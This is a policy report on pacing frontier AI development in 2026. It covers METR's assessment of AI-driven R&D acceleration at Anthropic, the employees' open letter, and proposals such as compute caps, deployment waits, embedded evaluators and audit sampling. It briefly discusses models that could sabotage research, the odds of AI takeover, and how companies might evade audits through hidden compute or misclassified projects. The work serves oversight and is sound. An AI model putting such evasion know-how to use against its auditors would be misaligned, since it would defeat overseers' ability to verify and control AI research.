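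The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

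The guess about AI's share is the weakest part. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may just have started using heavy reinforcement learning later. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 acceleration, and a benchmark trend can't separate their effect from AI's. Anthropic's internal records might, but outsiders can't see them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the grounds that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

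That is a reasonable motive, but it complicates oversight, because the records that could show whether AI research is speeding up might also help others speed it up. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what Anthropic had removed, so readers know where evidence is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz, who thinks the public figures understate the case, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

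The assessment was also a test of Anthropic's own trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, compared the new assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The outside judgment of the July models came in November, after Anthropic had produced newer internal models.

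### Which measures come early enough

| Measure | When a reading is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of pretraining loss | Before the training run | Doesn't register reinforcement learning |
| Measured pretraining loss | After pretraining, before reinforcement learning | The same, and companies can manipulate it |
| AI's share of research work | Continuously, while people are building the next model | Loosely related to actual progress |
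| Trend in capability scores | After several models | Doesn't reveal the cause |
| Test for a specific dangerous ability | Once the model exists | Tests saturate |
| Harm | After the harm | Too late to prevent it |

Only forecasts of a model's loss and measures of AI's share of research can warn of a dangerous model before it exists. Developers can forecast loss from scaling laws, at least while their methods stay the same. Neither measure shows that a model will be dangerous, so it would be hard to justify stopping a project because of one reading. They are better suited to deciding when outside evaluators should look more closely.

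A regulator could also set a capability threshold well below the dangerous level to allow time for testing. Anthropic's unreleased models rose from 175.8 on its capability index in August to 186.3 in November, or about 3.5 points a month. METR's judgment about the July models came almost four months later, so a regulator facing the same delay would need a margin of about 13 points, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1. The margin would have to grow if progress kept accelerating. But the regulator would first need to know what score is dangerous, and neither Pachocki nor Kaplan claims to know that for their scales.

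## Limits on how AI research is carried out, 2026

A government can still try to slow AI progress without knowing which capability score is dangerous. Supporters call this pacing, and it reached a wide audience on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't propose to ban any subject or method. The signers argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone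 gains if all cooperate but any player who cooperates alone loses.

Counts of the signatures differ because people kept signing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the total on the day of publication. The letter's website listed 1,171 names on July 29, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the same day. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included people who run the research, among them Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

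Agreeing on a definition of pacing was harder. Leicht (2026) complained about the term in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* in November: "No one knows what that means." Leicht added that opponents were attacking things supporters didn't want, while supporters claimed benefits that might never arrive. Several groups had offered definitions by then. Most relied on conduct rules, which apply to research on any subject.

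### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published four tentative options on August 5. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents them roughly in order of difficulty:

1. A temporary pause. Companies would spend all their computing on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training or experiments.
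2. Minimum shares of computing. At least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
3. An age limit. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research.
4. A ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

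The group would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and recommends choosing only one of the second and third options. All the numbers are examples.

Each option has loopholes. Before a pause, a company could stockpile machine-generated training data, and during one its engineers could still make models cheaper to run. Under the 70% rule, a company could hire a customer to do its research and then buy back the results. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their customers.

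The age limit would slow progress greatly if new models were about to speed up AI research and very little if they weren't, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose it. It would also delay when a model able to sabotage research could help build its successor. The public would usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, whereas companies now tend to use their strongest models internally first.

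The risk ceiling is the option that the group considered ideal in August, if governments could carry it out well. Its numbers are alarming. For the sake of example, the group supposes that the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A good regime might cut that to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies at the frontier, this works out at about 1% per company per month:

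1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

But slowing down lengthens the period. If it lasted a year longer, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the limit would have to fall to roughly 0.6% a month to keep the total near 40%. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Publication in place of judgment

Enforcing a minimum share for safety research requires identifying which research counts as safety research. Earlier evidence suggests that officials can't reliably tell from a proposal, and AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult, because companies know more than regulators and most projects mix safety with capability. Auditors would instead check whether the company had published its code and results.

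The idea depends on companies' self-interest. A company that used its safety share to develop a better training method would pay for the whole experiment and then give the method to its competitors. It would do better to keep such work in the 5% it can hide.

However, a company that must publish everything won't put its newest algorithms into safety experiments, so the experiments may reveal less about the models that people actually use. The group would therefore approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and let safety researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. The auditors would still have to recognize any gain in capability and make sure that the company published it. The group suggests starting the safety minimum at 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it to improve capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the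 exceptions work properly.

Publication also spreads whatever the research finds. Another safety method as useful as training with human feedback would reach every laboratory in the world, including those outside the rule. In its own model, the group assumes that some of this will happen and treats the 25% safety share as equivalent to another 5% of ordinary research in advancing capabilities. This doubles the amount that the rule appears to allow.

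### A plan that waits for a threshold

IFP is more cautious about the letter. It finds empirical support for the claim that companies are moving toward automated AI research, but thinks the claims about danger and pacing rest more on qualitative arguments. It also notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities.

Under IFP's plan, policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. The government would act only once an activity passed its threshold, by encouraging companies to move chips and staff out of it. Some would go to serving customers and building applications, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The rest would go to making models safer or helping society withstand new capabilities. AI could still improve much faster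 than it does now. IFP mainly wants to keep leaps like the one Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity from happening every week or every day.

This plan would do little harm if the fears prove groundless. But it requires somebody to name the dangerous activities in advance, a problem that conduct rules seemed to avoid. IFP lists as an open question whether pacing should cover research above a certain speed or research aimed at particular capabilities. Speed can be measured roughly, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. A list of dangerous capabilities not to pursue would be a category-based trigger, and would probably work about as well as earlier lists.

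Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are meant to prepare for that decision. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Others would create a data center whose workloads outsiders can fully verify and require companies to report on automated research. IFP chose its recommendations partly to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

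### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On November 30 he proposed five principles for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. Under his proposal, the government could also block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the public risk was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic had reason to want such a process after the unpublished export order in June.

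Amodei's proposed speed limit would restrict how companies carry out research. He describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on its chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, models would build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei would draw the line by time, whereas Khanna's bill would have to measure human involvement. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

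Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much.

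Critics thought the steps were far too small. The Swedish mathematician Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After seeing the 14-day figure, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

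### How much time the rules would buy

Forecasters have tried to estimate the delay from the proposed waits more carefully, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*; Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose a direct cap on the share of computing that a company spends on making its models more capable. Their example company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. In a shorter post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a 15% cap starting in January 2027.

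| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
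| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capability research | Rapid self-improvement | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waits cause little delay because research continues with the best model the company may already use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Postponing the training run causes even less delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of a year.

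These estimates are less certain than the table suggests. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model from January 2027. All the estimates come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement between Lifland's and those of Gould and Bostock mostly shows that they used it consistently. If the forecasting model overestimates how much AI speeds up research, every rule in the table would cause less delay, but the danger would also be smaller.

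In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the users elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research at once, while a lag matters more later, when each new model would otherwise speed up research considerably.

A wait also gives evaluators time to test a model before it helps build the next one. For this purpose, the speed of the tests matters more than the length of the wait. At the pace of METR's review of Anthropic's July models, even a 90-day wait would end before the results were ready. To finish in time, evaluators would have to work much faster or start before the wait begins.

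### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators, who would have roughly the same access to a company's systems as its employees. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and check that the practices work as described. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. METR's 11-week visit suggests what evaluators can find out and what a company may stop them from publishing. To help protect trade secrets, AI Futures Project suggests letting AI systems do some of the auditing, since a company can afterward shut down the copy that did the work and erase its memory.

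Even a simple waiting rule needs this kind of access. A company could break it by running a new model on computers that auditors don't know about. It could also have an outside firm do the research for it with the model, or use a competitor's new model while its own was waiting. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that almost any form of pacing first requires companies to account for all their computing and let auditors verify the account. Anthropic's pledge, as worded, covers only the model it has just trained.

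The government's own measure is looser because it is voluntary. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, September 30, 2026). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, although the White House was considering some (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

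Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. But an outside audit can mean anything from reading a company's reports to working in its offices for months. None of the reported commitments limits which models may assist research or how much computing power that research may use. The accord could put people in place to enforce such limits if Congress ever adopts them.

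### What an auditor still has to decide

Supporters of these rules hope to avoid judging which research is hazardous. The simpler rules largely achieve this, but each still requires someone to make some judgment.

| Rule | What somebody has to decide | Does the answer depend on future results? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, or 70% for customers | Did this computing serve an outside customer? | No |
| 25% for published safety work | Is the company's request to withhold something justified? | Sometimes |
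| Nine-month age limit | Is a newer model helping with AI research? | Rarely |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Does the model advance the frontier, and is the research aimed at capabilities? | Rarely |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | Is the model significantly more capable, and would the work improve future models? | Often |
| Cap on capability research | Does the work have any effect on capabilities? | Often |
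| IFP's plan | Which automated activities are likely to pose severe risks? | Yes |
| Ceiling on risk | How likely is this company to cause a catastrophe? | Yes |

Anthropic's pledge is similar to Amodei's proposed law but uses a different test. The pledge covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so whether it applies depends on a team's stated purpose. The proposed law would stop companies from using a model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", which could depend on effects that nobody learns until later. Purpose is much easier to check than effects, but also much easier to disguise. The 2012 biology policy made the same distinction between aims and anticipated results.

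Some ordinary tasks are hard to classify as allowed or forbidden. Engineers with a model that finished training last week could clearly ask it to fix the payroll software but not to design a better training method. Other requests are less clear. Repairing the network that connects the training chips may make the next training run cheaper, and studying why models deceive people may also make models more useful. The chip arithmetic and data filtering that Amodei calls mundane both help to build better models, and a strict age limit would forbid a new model to do either.

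AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to identify capability research "with some iteration". It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies exploited them. Dean and Larsen say they can't define capability research precisely and that there are many edge cases. They include any project that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and say the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large gains from research that falls outside the definition.

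They would have companies publish an account of their computing, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as something other than capability research. If a share q of that computing were really capability research, the chance of at least one such project appearing in the sample would be

1 − (1 − q)^30.

The chance that the sample includes misclassified computing is 96% if a tenth of the computing is misclassified, and 45% if a fiftieth is. If the sampling were repeated every two weeks, it would almost certainly pick up an example of even the smaller amount within a few months, but somebody would still have to recognize it from the description. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing, a company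 under a 15% cap could be using 21%.

All this is still easier than judging proposals for hazards. The auditors would look at what people and models are doing now, usually with logs, and only at a few companies. They wouldn't have to find ten dangerous projects among 10,000, because the rules would slow all AI research at those companies. A mistake would also do much less harm. If an auditor wrongly counted a harmless project as AI research, its researchers would have to use an older model, whereas a mistaken reviewer of flu experiments can end a project.

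The rules slow those companies' useful work along with the dangerous work, and they don't cover a small group elsewhere with a clever method and a few chips. An age limit also doesn't cap capability at a fixed level. The nine-month-old models of 2028 will presumably be much stronger than the newest models of 2026, and companies will be free to use them.

### Authority, China and capture

It isn't clear that a president could impose these rules alone. AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require companies to pace with almost no preparation, but concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. An agency with the power to compel audits might also need a new law. The 2023 executive order required only reports, and Mark and Scher's doubts about acting without Congress apply here too. A rule about which tools engineers may use is easier to defend under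 the First Amendment than a ban on teaching or publishing a method. The duty to publish safety research is more open to challenge, since courts also limit the government's power to compel speech.

The group suggests that state governments, or companies acting together, might be able to enforce some of the rules. But competitors who agree to slow down could face antitrust challenges. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further in most areas.

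Chinese competition is the strongest objection. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead by four to eight months, but that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a faster race might give China stronger models to steal.

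The length of the American lead over China matters especially for the age limit. If China is only four to eight months behind, its newest models are stronger than the nine-month-old ones American researchers would be allowed to use, so its researchers would have better AI assistants unless China adopted the same rule. A wait of 60 to 90 days would avoid this but gain much less time.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important lead is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much for AI as China does. As AI takes over more of the research, more chips will mean more automated researchers and more experiments, so the United States could make up lost time. Parrack notes that this could fail, for instance if export controls on chips broke down or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs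 separate. The argument also depends on the government noticing in time and letting companies speed up again. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and favors pausing now to give the United States time to negotiate with China.

Another objection is regulatory capture, in which the companies write their own rules. Amodei acknowledged in September that critics had accused Anthropic of this. His recent proposals are stricter than a company would normally want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as opposing a broad ban on state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and agrees with him on both. These positions do more to answer the charge of self-interest than the practical worry that auditors who work beside a company's staff for months may come to accept its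 view of the risks.

Rules that require more judgment are more vulnerable to capture. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues on the AI Futures Project's blog against letting companies proceed whenever they can persuade auditors that a model is safe, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors under pressure would probably approve risky models and give them "a stamp of approval". The group had warned in August that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on a fixed share of computing applies equally to every frontier company, and a bribed auditor who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. A government that distrusts either its auditors or its companies therefore has a reason to prefer the blunter rules.
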